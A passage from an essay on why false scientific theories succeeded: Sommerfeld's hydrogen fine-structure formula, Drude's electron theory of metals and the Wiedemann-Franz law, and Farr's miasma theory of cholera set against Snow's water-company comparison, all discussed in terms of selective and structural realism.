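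In the approximate formula, the splitting for *n* = 2 depends on the difference between the two values of *n*/*k*. This difference is 2 − 1 = 1 when *k* is 1 and 2, but 4 − 4/3 = 8/3 when *k* is 1/2 and 3/2.

| Theory | Waves | Spin | Values of *k* for *n* = 2 | Splitting relative to Sommerfeld's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld | no | no | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Schrödinger's relativistic equation | yes | no | 1/2 and 3/2 | 8/3 |
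| Dirac | yes | yes | 1 and 2 | 1 |

If Sommerfeld had known that electrons behave as waves but not that they have spin, his prediction would have been much worse. Kepler had the same problem with Mars, where correcting only one of two errors left the predicted positions just as inaccurate.

In 1983 the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn attributed the agreement to a symmetry that the two theories share, not to luck. Sommerfeld had simplified his problem by using a rotating frame of reference, in which the slowly turning ellipse stands still. Biedenharn found an exactly parallel step in the solution of Dirac's equation, after which the spin no longer appears explicitly. He also argued that wave mechanics makes no difference to the energies. Vickers objects that Biedenharn showed this last point only for the theory without relativity, which has a symmetry that relativity breaks.

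In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers wrote that a realist explanation of the fine-structure success, based on the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions, "is almost certainly impossible". He now argues that Sommerfeld's theory and quantum mechanics share enough mathematics to explain the success. Dropping a single term from the equation of quantum mechanics turns it into a form of classical mechanics, and that term does not affect the allowed energies of hydrogen. Relativity then changes both theories in corresponding ways. It makes Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits rotate and brings spin into Dirac's theory, although neither man added these effects as separate assumptions.

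Stefan Keppeler's calculations are the main difficulty for this view. Using an approximation halfway between classical and quantum mechanics, he showed that Sommerfeld's rules omit a term of one half and that spin exactly compensates for the omission. Vickers replies that "spin" means something different in this approximation, and that nobody can remove spin from Dirac's full theory to test its effect. This reply is unconvincing because Schrödinger's relativistic equation is a full wave theory without spin. Physicists use it for pions, spinless particles that can take an electron's place in an atom. Sommerfeld's theory would give the wrong splitting for a pion, because nothing in the theory distinguishes a pion from a heavy electron. It worked for electrons partly because they happen to have a spin of one half.

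But "miracle" overstates the coincidence. All three theories give the same formula except for the numbers in place of *k*. Vickers's shared structure is a good explanation of the formula, and Keppeler's cancellation is a good explanation of why Sommerfeld had the right numbers to put into it. Pizzochero compares the case with Drude's theory of metals, where two large errors cancel, and finds a structural explanation more promising for Sommerfeld because his entire formula survived.

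Vickers also gives up sorting a theory's assumptions into those that contributed to its success and those that did not. He thinks Sommerfeld's success should have made a physicist in 1916 somewhat more confident in the orbits and much more confident in the mathematics. This advice is reasonable, and someone could have followed it at the time. Kyle Stanford has argued that nineteenth-century physicists could not have made sense of light waves without an ether, and one might similarly argue that physicists in 1916 could not have made sense of the mathematics without orbits. Vickers answers that some physicists, including Peter Debye, already doubted the orbits.

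### Where the theory failed

Bohr's theory failed for atoms with more than one electron. In his model of ordinary helium, the two electrons sit on opposite sides of one circle. Their repulsion reduces the effective nuclear charge on each electron from 2 to 1.75. Removing both electrons should then take 2 × 1.75² × 13.6 = 83.3 electronvolts, where 13.6 is the energy needed to remove hydrogen's electron. Removing the second electron alone takes 4 × 13.6 = 54.4, so removing the first should take 28.9. The measured value is 24.6, which makes the prediction 17 per cent too high. For ionised helium, which has only one electron, the theory had matched measurement to five digits.

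*Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025) describes a decade of attempts to do better. Alfred Landé, Irving Langmuir, Edwin Kemble and Hendrik Kramers tried orbits of different sizes, shapes and tilts, but none produced a satisfactory model of the atom.

The theory also failed to predict how a magnetic field splits many spectral lines. It allowed for three components, but many lines split into more, which physicists called the anomalous Zeeman effect. The two yellow lines of sodium, for example, split into four and six. The extra components come from spin, which the theory left out. The same omission had done no harm to Sommerfeld's formula.

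Even for hydrogen, the theory gave the energies of the states but not the brightness of the lines. Predicting a spectrum also required rules for which jumps between states occur and how often. Vickers cites the historian Helge Kragh, who counted six versions of Sommerfeld's theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in these rules. None of them fitted the hydrogen measurements perfectly.

The theory also gave the wrong orbital angular momentum for the electron in hydrogen's lowest state. Bohr's rule gives *h*/2π, but quantum mechanics gives zero. Physicists could not easily have noticed the error, because an experiment seemed to support Bohr's value. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, and the beam split in two by about the amount expected from one electron with an orbital angular momentum of *h*/2π. Silver's outer electron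 also has zero orbital angular momentum, and its magnetism comes from its spin. The spin angular momentum is half of *h*/2π but produces about twice as much magnetism per unit, so the splitting is about the same.

### What lasted

Physicists gave up the orbits but kept the idea that atoms have stationary states and the rule that *hν* is the energy lost in a jump between them. They also kept Bohr's expression for the Rydberg constant and Sommerfeld's formula for the energies. The quantum number *n* still labels the same energies, although *k* has a new meaning.

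The correction for the moving nucleus was especially useful. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013) reports that Fowler used it in 1914 to calculate from spectra that a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, give or take 12. The modern figure is 1,836.15. Bohr also realised that forms of an element whose nuclei differ in mass should have slightly different spectra. In 1932 Harold Urey, George Murphy and Ferdinand Brickwedde used this effect to discover deuterium, the form of hydrogen with a nucleus about twice as heavy. Its red line is only 0.18 nanometres from ordinary hydrogen's.

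Much of what Bohr published in 1913 did not last. The first of his three papers, on hydrogen, became famous. The other two described rings of electrons in heavier atoms and in molecules such as water and methane. Kragh notes in his 2022 edition of *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* that Bohr had worked out the main content of those two papers before he drafted the first.

By 1915, however, Bohr had a good idea of which assumptions to trust. He wrote that stationary states and the frequency rule seemed to hold generally, because they explained a pattern that spectroscopists had found in the lines of many elements. He was more guarded about using ordinary mechanics inside the atom, since it led to difficulties whenever there was more than one electron, and he suggested restricting it to cases where it gives a repeating orbit. The assumptions he trusted most survived, and he chose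 them by how many different kinds of atom they worked for. He wrongly doubted the frequency rule in one case, when he said that it would need modification to deal with magnetic fields.

### Working with a theory known to be inconsistent

It was clear that something was wrong with Bohr's theory even before a better one existed. Bohr used ordinary mechanics to calculate the orbits but ignored the electrodynamics that went with it. He wrote in 1913 that there could be "no question of a mechanical foundation" for his calculations, and called them preliminary and hypothetical. In a lecture that December, published as *On the Spectrum of Hydrogen* (1914), he told the Danish Physical Society that physicists who accepted Planck's theory had "definitely parted with the coherent group of ideas" behind ordinary electrodynamics. He limited the contradiction by applying mechanics only within a stationary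 state and the frequency rule only to transitions between states.

Other physicists objected at once. Rutherford asked how an electron decides what frequency to emit, since it seemed to need to know beforehand where it would stop. Paul Ehrenfest wrote that if this was the way to reach the goal, he would have to give up physics. James Jeans said that the only justification for the assumptions so far was "the very weighty one of success".

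These doubts made the theory easier to replace. The historian Max Jammer called it "a lamentable hodgepodge" of principles and recipes, and *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) says this lack of a consistent framework prompted Heisenberg to look for a new foundation in 1925. He built his theory on observable quantities, such as the frequencies of spectral lines, and left out the electron's position in its orbit. Schrödinger published his wave equation in 1926. Both theories gave Bohr's energies for hydrogen, and Heisenberg used the new mechanics that year to explain the spectrum of helium.

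Heisenberg's paper came only twelve years after Bohr's first, far less time than chemists needed to give up phlogiston. The comparison is rough, because there were many more physicists in the 1920s and they had much better data. Not everyone remained as cautious as Bohr had been in 1913. According to Kragh, mainstream physicists came to believe after Paschen's measurements that Sommerfeld's explanation of the hydrogen spectrum was completely true. In February 1925, when the theory was failing nearly everywhere else, Heisenberg still wrote that "the hydrogen atom is in good shape". Bohr thought this success had held physicists back. In January 1926 he told the Swedish physicist Carl Oseen that if the agreement had been less exact, "we should not have been tempted to apply mechanics as crudely" as they had.

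## Drude's theory of metals: a correct ratio from two cancelling errors

Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen worked partly because two omissions cancelled. In 1900, the German physicist Paul Drude published the first quantitative electron theory of metals, whose main success depended on a much larger cancellation. In 1927, Sommerfeld supplied the theory that revealed this cancellation.

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that, at a given temperature, thermal conductivity divided by electrical conductivity is nearly the same for different metals. About twenty years later Ludvig Lorenz found that this ratio rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. Dividing by the temperature as well therefore gives a number that hardly varies:

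*L* = *κ*/(*σT*) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²,

where *κ* is the thermal conductivity, *σ* the electrical conductivity and *T* the absolute temperature. Physicists call this rule the Wiedemann-Franz law, and *L* the Lorenz number. Among the metals that Pizzochero lists, it ranges only from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium. The conductivities themselves vary far more. Silver, for example, conducts electricity about 13 times as well as lead.

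### Electrons as a gas

Physicists had discovered the electron only three years before Drude wrote *Zur Elektronentheorie der Metalle*. He proposed that a metal contains a gas of electrons, and he borrowed the mathematics of ordinary gases to describe it. In the version that textbooks now teach, the electrons fly in straight lines, ignore one another and bounce off heavy ions that stay in place. (Drude also allowed for positive particles that could move.) The Lorenz number then follows in four steps:

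1. An electric field *E* accelerates an electron of charge *e* and mass *m* at a rate *eE*/*m*, until a collision sends it off in a random direction. If electrons have been accelerating for an average time *τ*, they drift along at a speed *eEτ*/*m*. With *n* electrons per unit volume, this gives *σ* = *ne*²*τ*/*m*.
2. Electrons arriving from the hotter side of the metal carry more energy than those arriving from the colder side. The theory of gases gives *κ* = *v*²*τc*/3, where *v*² is the electrons' average squared speed and *c* is their heat capacity per unit volume.
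3. Dividing one by the other gives *L* = *mv*²*c*/(3*ne*²*T*). The collision time *τ*, which nobody knew, has cancelled.
4. In an ordinary gas, *mv*² = 3*k*T and *c* = 3*nk*/2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. So

*L* = (3/2)(*k*/*e*)² = 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K².

This number is the same for every metal and every temperature, as the law requires, and it is about half the measured value.

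Drude's own formula had 3 in place of 3/2, which gives 2.23 × 10⁻⁸. The measurements he used for silver give 2.35 × 10⁻⁸ in modern units, so the agreement looked excellent. Singh (2024), in *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction*, traces the extra factor of two to Drude's treatment of the time between collisions. Drude assumed that an electron has, on average, been accelerating for half that time, which halved his electrical conductivity. For the thermal conductivity, he used an existing formula from the theory of gases and put in the full time. Sauer, in *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922*, points out that the electrical half of the calculation is correct if every electron travels for exactly the same time between collisions. But Singh's derivation shows that this assumption would also halve the thermal conductivity, so Drude's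 ratio would still be wrong.

Drude claimed only to have found the right order of magnitude. He needed the number of molecules in a given volume of gas, and published estimates differed by a factor of 100. The value he chose made his constant for the energy of a gas particle about a fifth of what the silver data required. But the formula depends only on the ratio *k*/*e*, which equals the gas constant divided by the charge that deposits one mole of silver in electrolysis, and chemists knew both well. In his dissertation on metals, *studier over metallernes elektrontheori*, Niels Bohr credited the close agreement to an article that Max Reinganum published later in 1900. Einstein read that article the following year and wrote, in a letter that Sauer quotes, that it had "completely convinced me about the electron theory".

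### What Sommerfeld changed

Drude could not have known that electrons obey the exclusion principle, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1925. At most two electrons, with opposite spins, can share the same state of motion. The electrons in a metal must therefore fill states of higher and higher energy, even at absolute zero. The energy of the highest filled state, called the Fermi energy *ε*, is about 5.5 electronvolts in silver, whereas *kT* at room temperature is about 0.025 electronvolts.

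This has two consequences. The electrons at the top move much faster than the molecules of a gas at the same temperature would. And most electrons can't absorb any heat, because the states just above theirs are already full. According to *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (2017), Sommerfeld saw the proofs of a paper in which Pauli applied these ideas to the magnetism of metals, and decided to extend them to the rest of the theory. He presented the results at Como in September 1927 and published them in full in 1928. In place of Drude's values he had

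*v*² = 2*ε*/*m* and *c* = (π²/2)(*kT*/*ε*)*nk*.

When these go into step 3, the Fermi energy cancels:

*L* = (π²/3)(*k*/*e*)² = 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K².

For silver at 18 °C, Drude's squared speed was 146 times too small and his heat capacity was 67 times too large. The Lorenz number depends on their product, so the errors mostly cancelled. Pizzochero asks what would have happened if someone had corrected only one of them. The answers for silver are below.

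| Squared speed | Heat capacity | Predicted *L* (10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²) | Compared with the measured 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.11 | 2.1 times too small |
| Sommerfeld's | Drude's | 163 | 69 times too large |
| Drude's | Sommerfeld's | 0.017 | 140 times too small |
| Sommerfeld's | Sommerfeld's | 2.44 | 4 per cent too large |

Correcting only the electrons' speed or only their heat capacity brings Drude's theory closer to the truth but makes its prediction of the Lorenz number far worse. Either correction alone also makes the predicted effect of temperature wrong. Between 18 and 100 °C, *κ*/*σ* should rise by a factor of 1.28, as it does for silver in Drude's table of measurements. With only the speed corrected, the theory predicts no rise, and with only the heat capacity corrected, it predicts a rise by a factor of 1.64.

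A physicist who corrected only one of the errors would therefore have had a strong reason to undo the correction. Something like this happened to Einstein. Impurities add the same amount to a metal's resistance at every temperature. In Drude's theory this amount is proportional to the electrons' speed, so the observation suggests that their speed does not depend on temperature, as Sommerfeld later found. Einstein (1922), in *Theoretical remark on the superconductivity of metals*, considered this possibility and ruled it out because it would mean sacrificing "the only success of the theory", its explanation of the Wiedemann-Franz law. He was right that changing the speed alone would ruin the explanation.

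### Tests in which the errors do not cancel

Measuring something that combines the same quantities differently can expose a cancellation like this. The Lorenz number depends on the electrons' squared speed times their heat capacity, so a good test would depend on only the speed or only the heat capacity.

The obvious quantity to check was the heat capacity. At room temperature the atoms of most solids contribute about 3*k* each, a rule that chemists had known since 1819. If each free electron added 3*k*/2, a metal with one free electron per atom would need 50 per cent more heat than an insulator with the same number of atoms to warm by the same amount. Experimenters found no such difference. In Sommerfeld's theory, the electrons in silver add less than 1 per cent.

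Supporters of the classical theory could reply that only a few electrons are free, and Einstein still listed this as a requirement in 1922. This assumption did not affect the theory's account of the Wiedemann-Franz law, because the number of free electrons cancels out of the Lorenz number.

The errors do not cancel in the thermopower, the voltage between the ends of a metal per degree of temperature difference. The classical thermopower is *c*/(3*ne*), so it depends only on the heat capacity per electron, *c*/*n*. *The Drude Model*, a teaching article from 2024, gives the result as *k*/2*e*, or 43 microvolts per degree for every metal. The measured value for silver is about 1.5. Sommerfeld's theory gives about 0.65, which is much closer but has the wrong sign for silver.

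Drude came very close to this test in the same paper, when he estimated the Thomson effect, the extra heat that a current gives off or absorbs when it flows between hot and cold parts of a metal. This effect also depends on the heat that each electron carries. His estimate was ten times as large as the strongest effects on record, such as the one in bismuth. Drude wrote that the observed effects were of the order of magnitude he had calculated, and counted this in the theory's favour. His standard was reasonable given how poorly he knew the constants, but it was too loose to reveal the problem.

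Another warning came in 1905, when the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz redid the calculation more carefully. He let the electrons' speeds vary, whereas Drude had given them all the same speed, and he treated collisions consistently. His answer was 2(*k*/*e*)², or 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is 37 per cent below the measurement for silver, while Drude's was only 5 per cent below. Sauer calls the theory's numerical results "somewhat fragile" for this reason. If the close agreement had come from a correct picture of electrons, a more careful calculation should have preserved it. Yet the theory kept its reputation for another two decades. Lorentz still took Drude's "belle théorie" as his starting point in his 1924 conference paper, *Application de la théorie des électrons aux propriétés des métaux*.

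### How much was coincidence?

Pizzochero uses Drude's success to argue that coincidence can be a genuine explanation, since physicists can say exactly which errors cancelled. Pizzochero also counts the Lorenz number as a novel prediction, because Drude did not use it to build his theory. That is true of the number's size, but the theory deserves less credit for predicting that the ratio is the same in all metals. Einstein recalled that this regularity, the Wiedemann-Franz law, was one of the reasons physicists first thought that electrons carry heat.

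A realist can reply that success generally indicates truth and that one exception does not matter, just as one student who cheats does not show that good marks are a poor guide to understanding. Pizzochero answers that realists have defended their view by examining particular theories, so they cannot ignore the ones that do not fit. The realist's reply is also of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a single theory, since they cannot tell from the general pattern whether that theory is the exception.

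Realists can also point out that electrons exist, as Drude assumed. Pizzochero objects that a theory can be about real things and still describe them falsely. But Drude was also right that the same particles carry both charge and heat, and that the same collisions slow both flows, which is why *τ* cancels in the ratio.

This suggests a better answer, that the cancellation was less accidental than it looks. Drude's two errors both came from not knowing the exclusion principle. Both are proportional to *ε*/*kT*, but one made a quantity too small and the other made a quantity too large. They therefore cancel in every ordinary metal at every ordinary temperature, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated.

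*On the Calculation of Lorenz Numbers for Complex Thermoelectric Materials* (Wang, Askarpour and colleagues, 2017) uses a formula that helps to explain why. In it, the Lorenz number equals (*k*/*e*)² times the variance of the energies of the electrons that carry the current, measured in units of *kT*. Variance measures how widely the energies are spread, regardless of how high they are. Heat spreads them over a range of roughly *kT*, both in a classical gas and at the top of Sommerfeld's filled states. The variance is π²/3, or about 3.3, in an ordinary metal. In a thin classical gas of electrons, it is 2 if vibrations of the atoms deflect the electrons and 4 if charged impurities do.

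Any theory with these features will give a Lorenz number of about the right size, even if it is badly wrong about how fast the electrons move. Pizzochero doubts that a structural realist can explain Drude's success, because Sommerfeld did not keep the equations for speed and heat capacity. But the shared formula provides much of that explanation, since it accounts for the form of the law and the rough size of the constant. The agreement to within 5 per cent that impressed Einstein was luck, and resulted partly from a mistake.

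### What lasted

The formula for electrical conductivity, *σ* = *ne*²*τ*/*m*, survived almost unchanged. It contains neither the heat capacity nor the speed of the electrons between collisions, so neither of Drude's two large errors affects it. In quantum theory, an electric field still gives every electron the same extra momentum, which collisions then remove. Physicists often replace *m* with an "effective mass" that accounts for the pull of the ions. They also interpret *τ* differently, because vibrations and impurities deflect electrons, while a perfectly regular arrangement of ions does not.

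*The Drude Model* describes *τ* as a "black box" that hid what nobody yet knew about the microscopic world. The formula works well when physicists infer *τ* from measurements. If they instead calculate *τ* from Drude's picture, assuming that an electron hits an ion after travelling the distance between neighbouring atoms, the predicted conductivity of copper is about 13 times too small. At room temperature, an electron in copper travels past more than a hundred atoms between collisions.

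Most introductory courses on solids still begin with Drude's theory, because his derivation is short and the formula extends easily to alternating currents. A physics lecturer's blog post, *teaching students to be more critical* (2015), uses the theory as an example of getting the right answer for the wrong reasons.

Lorentz's figure of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ also lasted, although it is wrong for metals. In a semiconductor with few free electrons, the exclusion principle hardly matters and the electrons behave like a classical gas. *On the Lorenz number of multi-band materials* (2017) gives this figure as the expected value for such semiconductors, but shows that the true value can be up to 50 per cent higher in some materials.

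The Wiedemann-Franz law itself has exceptions, some of them extreme. *Universality in quantum critical flow of charge and heat in ultra-clean graphene* (2025) reports a Lorenz number nearly 300 times Sommerfeld's value in very pure graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The researchers found it where negative and positive charge carriers are equally common. There the two kinds can flow in the same direction, carrying heat but no net charge, so the link Drude relied on between heat and charge currents no longer holds.

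In 1922, five years before Sommerfeld's work, Einstein thought that the theory's hypothesis that moving electrons carry the current might remain valid permanently, and that the Wiedemann-Franz law might follow from some other theory in which electrons carry both charge and heat. He was right on both points. But in the same paper he suggested, wrongly, that metals contain no free electrons and that current passes along chains of atoms that exchange electrons.

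## Miasma: public health measures based on a false theory of disease

The miasma theory of disease had higher stakes than physicists' mistaken ideas about electrons in metals, because officials in nineteenth-century Britain relied on it to protect people from epidemics. The theory held that rotting matter gives off a poison, called miasma, which spreads through the air and makes people ill.

Cholera, one of the most frightening diseases of the time, killed 53,293 people in England and Wales in 1849, about half of them within a day of the first clear symptoms. People catch it by swallowing bacteria from an infected person's faeces, usually in water, but nobody had yet shown this.

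William Farr developed the most sophisticated version of the theory. He was in charge of statistics at the General Register Office, which recorded deaths in England and Wales. The chemist Justus von Liebig had explained fermentation as a chemical change that spreads from one substance to another, as yeast spreads it through unfermented beer. Farr thought that decaying matter could enter the blood and spread a similar change there, so he called such diseases "zymotic", from the Greek for fermentation. *Against Selective Realism(s)* (Tulodziecki 2016) shows how much the theory explained. According to the theory, epidemics often came in warm weather because matter rots faster in the heat, and they were worst in crowded, dirty districts because more filth collected there. It also held that people caught some diseases only once because their blood had run out of material to ferment.

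### Farr's law of elevation

In 1852 Farr published a report on the epidemic of 1848 to 1849, and long extracts from it appear in *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*. He reasoned that miasma would be thickest over low ground by the river, where filth collected, and would thin out as it rose "like smoke". When he grouped London's districts by their height above the high-water mark of the Thames, he found that the death rate fell steadily as the ground rose. He expressed this as

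*c* = *c*′(*e*′ + *a*)/(*e* + *a*),

where *c* is the death rate at elevation *e*, *c*′ is the rate at a higher elevation *e*′, and *a* is a constant. Farr explained that the death rate is inversely proportional to the height at which people live if their rooms are, on average, 13 feet above the ground. This amounts to setting *a* at 13. If we start from the observed rate at 90 feet, the formula then gives the figures in the last column below.

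| Elevation of district (feet) | Elevation used in formula (feet) | Observed deaths per 10,000 people | Deaths per 10,000 from formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 | 10 | 102 | 99 |
| 20–40 | 30 | 65 | 53 |
| 40–60 | 50 | 34 | 36 |
| 60–80 | 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 80–100 | 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 20 |
| 350 (Hampstead) | 350 | 7 | 6 |

Farr worked out the formula from these same death rates, so the fit, though impressive, does not test it. He then checked the formula against smaller areas within each district and wrote that the result "entirely confirms the announced law", but this was not an independent test either, since it mostly used the same deaths. A better test came from Liverpool. According to Tulodziecki's *Structural realism beyond physics* (2016), the city's health officer, William Duncan, grouped its districts by elevation and found that they followed the law too.

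### Low ground and bad water

Farr also compared districts by their water supply. Where companies took water from the Thames at Kew and Hammersmith, upstream of most of London, 15 people in 10,000 died of cholera. The rate was 48 in districts that used smaller rivers, and 123 in those that used the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge, where it was full of sewage. Death rates thus differed eightfold by water supply, compared with sixfold between Farr's lowest districts and the one at 100 feet. But he judged that elevation was more consistently related to cholera.

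The two were hard to separate because the lowest districts generally drank the worst water. Farr himself reported that eight of the nine lowest districts got their water from the Southwark and Lambeth companies and had death rates between 97 and 205 per 10,000 people, while the ninth, Westminster, used the Chelsea company and had a rate of only 68.

Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera that affected London*, reanalysed Farr's figures for 38 districts. They examined eight possible explanations using logistic regression, which can estimate the effect of one factor while allowing for others, and concluded that the data highlight the importance of the water supply. Anyone can repeat the analysis with the figures in HistData's *Cholera* dataset.

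A district's water company doesn't fully explain its death rate, however. Clerkenwell and West London both got their water from the New River company, but their death rates were 19 and 96. West London was on the edge of the Thames, and some of its people may have been exposed to sewage in other ways.

### What the theory led people to do

Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the campaign for sanitary reform, wanted to use running water to flush waste out of cities before it could rot. In 1842 he admitted that this would pollute rivers, but he considered that harm tiny compared with the harm of leaving filth where people lived.

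From 1847 London's sewer commissioners made householders replace their cesspools, the pits that held sewage under or near their homes, with drains to sewers that emptied into the Thames. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette later estimated that London had got rid of 30,000 cesspools in about six years. But several companies took drinking water from the same stretch of the Thames, and the tide carried sewage back upstream past their intakes twice a day. Nobody can say how many of London's 14,137 cholera deaths in 1849 resulted from this policy, because the river was already dirty when it began.

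Two smaller towns, Hull and Exeter, show the danger more clearly. Hull had a scanty supply of spring water during the 1832 epidemic, when about 300 people died. It then switched to a river that received half the town's sewage, and 1,178 died in 1849. Exeter instead moved its water intake to two miles above the town, and its deaths fell from 347 to 44. In *Cholera and the Water Supply*, Snow used both towns as evidence that polluted water spread the disease.

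The same fear of bad air also led to one of the great successes of public health. In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so foul that Parliament let London's Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million to build new sewers. Bazalgette designed them to carry waste to outfalls well downstream of the city. London had no major cholera epidemic after 1866, partly because of the sewers and partly because of cleaner sources of water and better filtering.

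A false theory could lead to both results because only some of the actions it recommended were also right under the true theory.

| Action | If bad air spreads cholera | If water spreads cholera |
|---|---|---|
| Remove rotting waste from streets and homes | Helps | Helps, if the waste stays out of drinking water |
| Empty cesspools into a river that people drink from | Helps, by moving the smell away from homes | Spreads the disease |
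| Carry sewage well downstream of the city | Helps | Helps |
| Take drinking water from above the sewage | Does little | Helps |
| Move to higher ground | Helps | Helps only if the water there is cleaner |

Supporters of the miasma theory had some reason to worry about a filthy river. Farr calculated that four million gallons of water evaporated from the Thames in London every summer day, and thought the vapour poisoned the air at night. But by their theory, a smelly river was better than a cesspool beneath the floor. Only someone who suspected the water of causing disease had a strong reason to ask where the sewage went in relation to the water pipes.

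People who did not know which theory was true could still look for actions that were right under both, as AI laboratories can when they make safety decisions based on unproven theories. In 1852, Farr was not convinced that cholera spread through drinking water, but he wrote that the risk was "too tremendous to be incurred" by a city that could get clean water. Parliament passed a law that year requiring companies to stop taking water from the tidal Thames by 1855.

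### Snow's comparison of two water companies

John Snow, a London doctor, had argued since 1849 that the poison of cholera multiplies in the intestines, leaves the body in the patient's diarrhoea and infects anyone who swallows it. Farr called this in many respects the most important theory so far, but he wanted better evidence. In 1853 he wrote that a decisive test would need two groups of people who lived at the same elevation and in similar circumstances but drank different water, and he didn't think London could provide them.

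In south London, the Lambeth company and the Southwark and Vauxhall company had competed for customers, and their pipes ran down many of the same streets. Neighbours often had different suppliers, and Snow could find no difference between the two companies' customers in wealth, housing or occupation. In 1849 both companies took water from the dirty part of the Thames, and the death rate was 136 per 10,000 in districts that used both suppliers and 147 in those that used only Southwark and Vauxhall. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while Southwark and Vauxhall kept its intake at Battersea.

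When cholera returned in 1854, Snow and an assistant visited the homes of people who had died and asked which company supplied them. Many tenants did not know, because their landlords paid the bill. Snow found that he could tell the two supplies apart by adding silver nitrate, which turns salty water cloudy, since the water from Battersea contained about 40 times as much salt. His results for the first seven weeks of the epidemic were as follows:

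| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55 |

The death rate was more than eight times as high among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers as among Lambeth's. Miasma theory could not easily explain this, because the two companies' customers were neighbours who breathed the same air.

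Snow's totals also include streets that only one company served, so not all the customers he compared were neighbours. But differences in elevation could hardly explain such a large gap. If Southwark and Vauxhall's customers lived 5 feet above the river, then by Farr's formula Lambeth's would have had to live almost 140 feet above it, but most of them lived on the same low ground.

### How Farr changed his mind

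Farr had already begun to give water more weight. In 1853 he corrected London's death rates for elevation and found that large differences remained, which he attributed to impure water. The next year he had registrars record the water supply of houses where people died of cholera, which extended Snow's inquiry to the rest of the epidemic.

Most medical authorities still rejected Snow's theory. In 1855 a government committee that included Farr dismissed his explanation of an outbreak around a water pump in Soho. Supporters of the miasma theory could account for the danger of foul water by treating it as one more source of bad air. The physician Henry Acland did this when he studied the 1854 outbreak in Oxford, so, according to Scientific American's *The Topography of Disease*, he paid no attention to where people got their drinking water. He carefully recorded temperature, wind, rain and ozone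 instead, and found that none of them rose and fell with the number of new cases.

Farr was better able to correct his mistake because he had collected figures on water as well as elevation. In 1866, eight years after Snow died, cholera killed about 5,600 people in London, mostly in the East End. Farr noticed that the deaths clustered in the area served by the East London Water Company. The company denied supplying unfiltered water, but customers had found eels in their pipes. Investigators discovered that the company had used an uncovered reservoir near the polluted River Lea.

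The low-lying districts of south London, which had suffered worst in 1849, largely escaped. Their elevation had not changed, but both water companies there now drew their supply from upstream of London's sewage. Farr concluded that water had spread the disease, though he kept much of his zymotic theory. He remarked that people had blamed air for so long partly because no company sold it, so nobody paid experts to defend it.

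Stieva (2023) notes that deaths followed a different pattern in each of London's epidemics of 1849, 1854 and 1866. Tulodziecki reports that the later epidemics did not fit the elevation law and that scientists abandoned it.

### Is miasma a hard case for selective realism?

Selective realists believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Tulodziecki argues that this would have required them to believe in miasma. She finds three assumptions behind Farr's law: decaying matter gives off a substance that causes disease, the air holds this substance, and people catch the disease through the air. She thinks nobody could remove or weaken any of these assumptions and still derive the law, yet later scientists rejected all three.

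She makes the same argument about the chemist Robert Angus Smith, who measured organic matter in the air of Manchester. He found the most in the districts with the highest death rates, as the miasma theory predicted.

Farr did make these assumptions, but he did not need all of them. In the same report he described a second route from filth to disease, in which sewage from houses on a hillside flows through the streets below and makes the ground and the wells fouler towards the river. He left open whether the poison entered the body in air or in water. He could expect more deaths on low ground by assuming only that something in filth causes cholera and that people lower down take in more of it, which was broadly true of London in 1849. By Alai's test, the assumption about air was not essential. Vickers, in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the pmi*, similarly argues that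 a claim can play a part in a theory without deserving belief.

The weaker claim does not yield Farr's exact formula, but neither do Tulodziecki's three assumptions, because Farr had to fit the formula to the deaths. The general pattern is also doubtful as a novel prediction, because Farr quoted an army surgeon's report on the Indian epidemic of 1817 that had already described cholera as rarer and less deadly on high, dry ground. Smith's prediction does depend on the air, but its success is weak evidence for miasma, because crowded, dirty districts are likely to have both foul air and high death rates whether or not the air causes the deaths.

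Tulodziecki also raises a problem for structural realists, who expect the mathematical part of a successful theory to last. Some of Farr's laws did last, including his description of how deaths rise and fall during an epidemic, which he worked out from smallpox. When cattle plague reached Britain in 1865, politicians feared it would destroy the country's herds. Farr used his law to predict that the outbreak would soon peak and decline. The *British Medical Journal* disagreed, but he was right. Tulodziecki argues that Farr could not have known that this law would survive and the elevation law would not.

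He did have one good reason to trust the elevation law less than the law of epidemics, though it could not show that the elevation law was wrong. The law of epidemics had worked for two diseases, one in people and one in cattle, whereas all the evidence Tulodziecki cites for the elevation law comes from a single cholera epidemic.

The reply to Tulodziecki defends selective realism by giving up any claim about how cholera spreads. The weaker claim that remains was enough to justify removing filth from people's homes, but Chadwick and the sewer commissioners also had to decide whether it was safe to put the filth in the river. That depended on how cholera spread, and they assumed it spread through the air, although Farr's figures had never separated the effects of air from those of water.

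## What the lasting results had in common

Like the miasma theory, the other five theories produced some results that lasted and some that did not.

| Theory | False assumption | Best-known success | Did the success need the false part? | What survived | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
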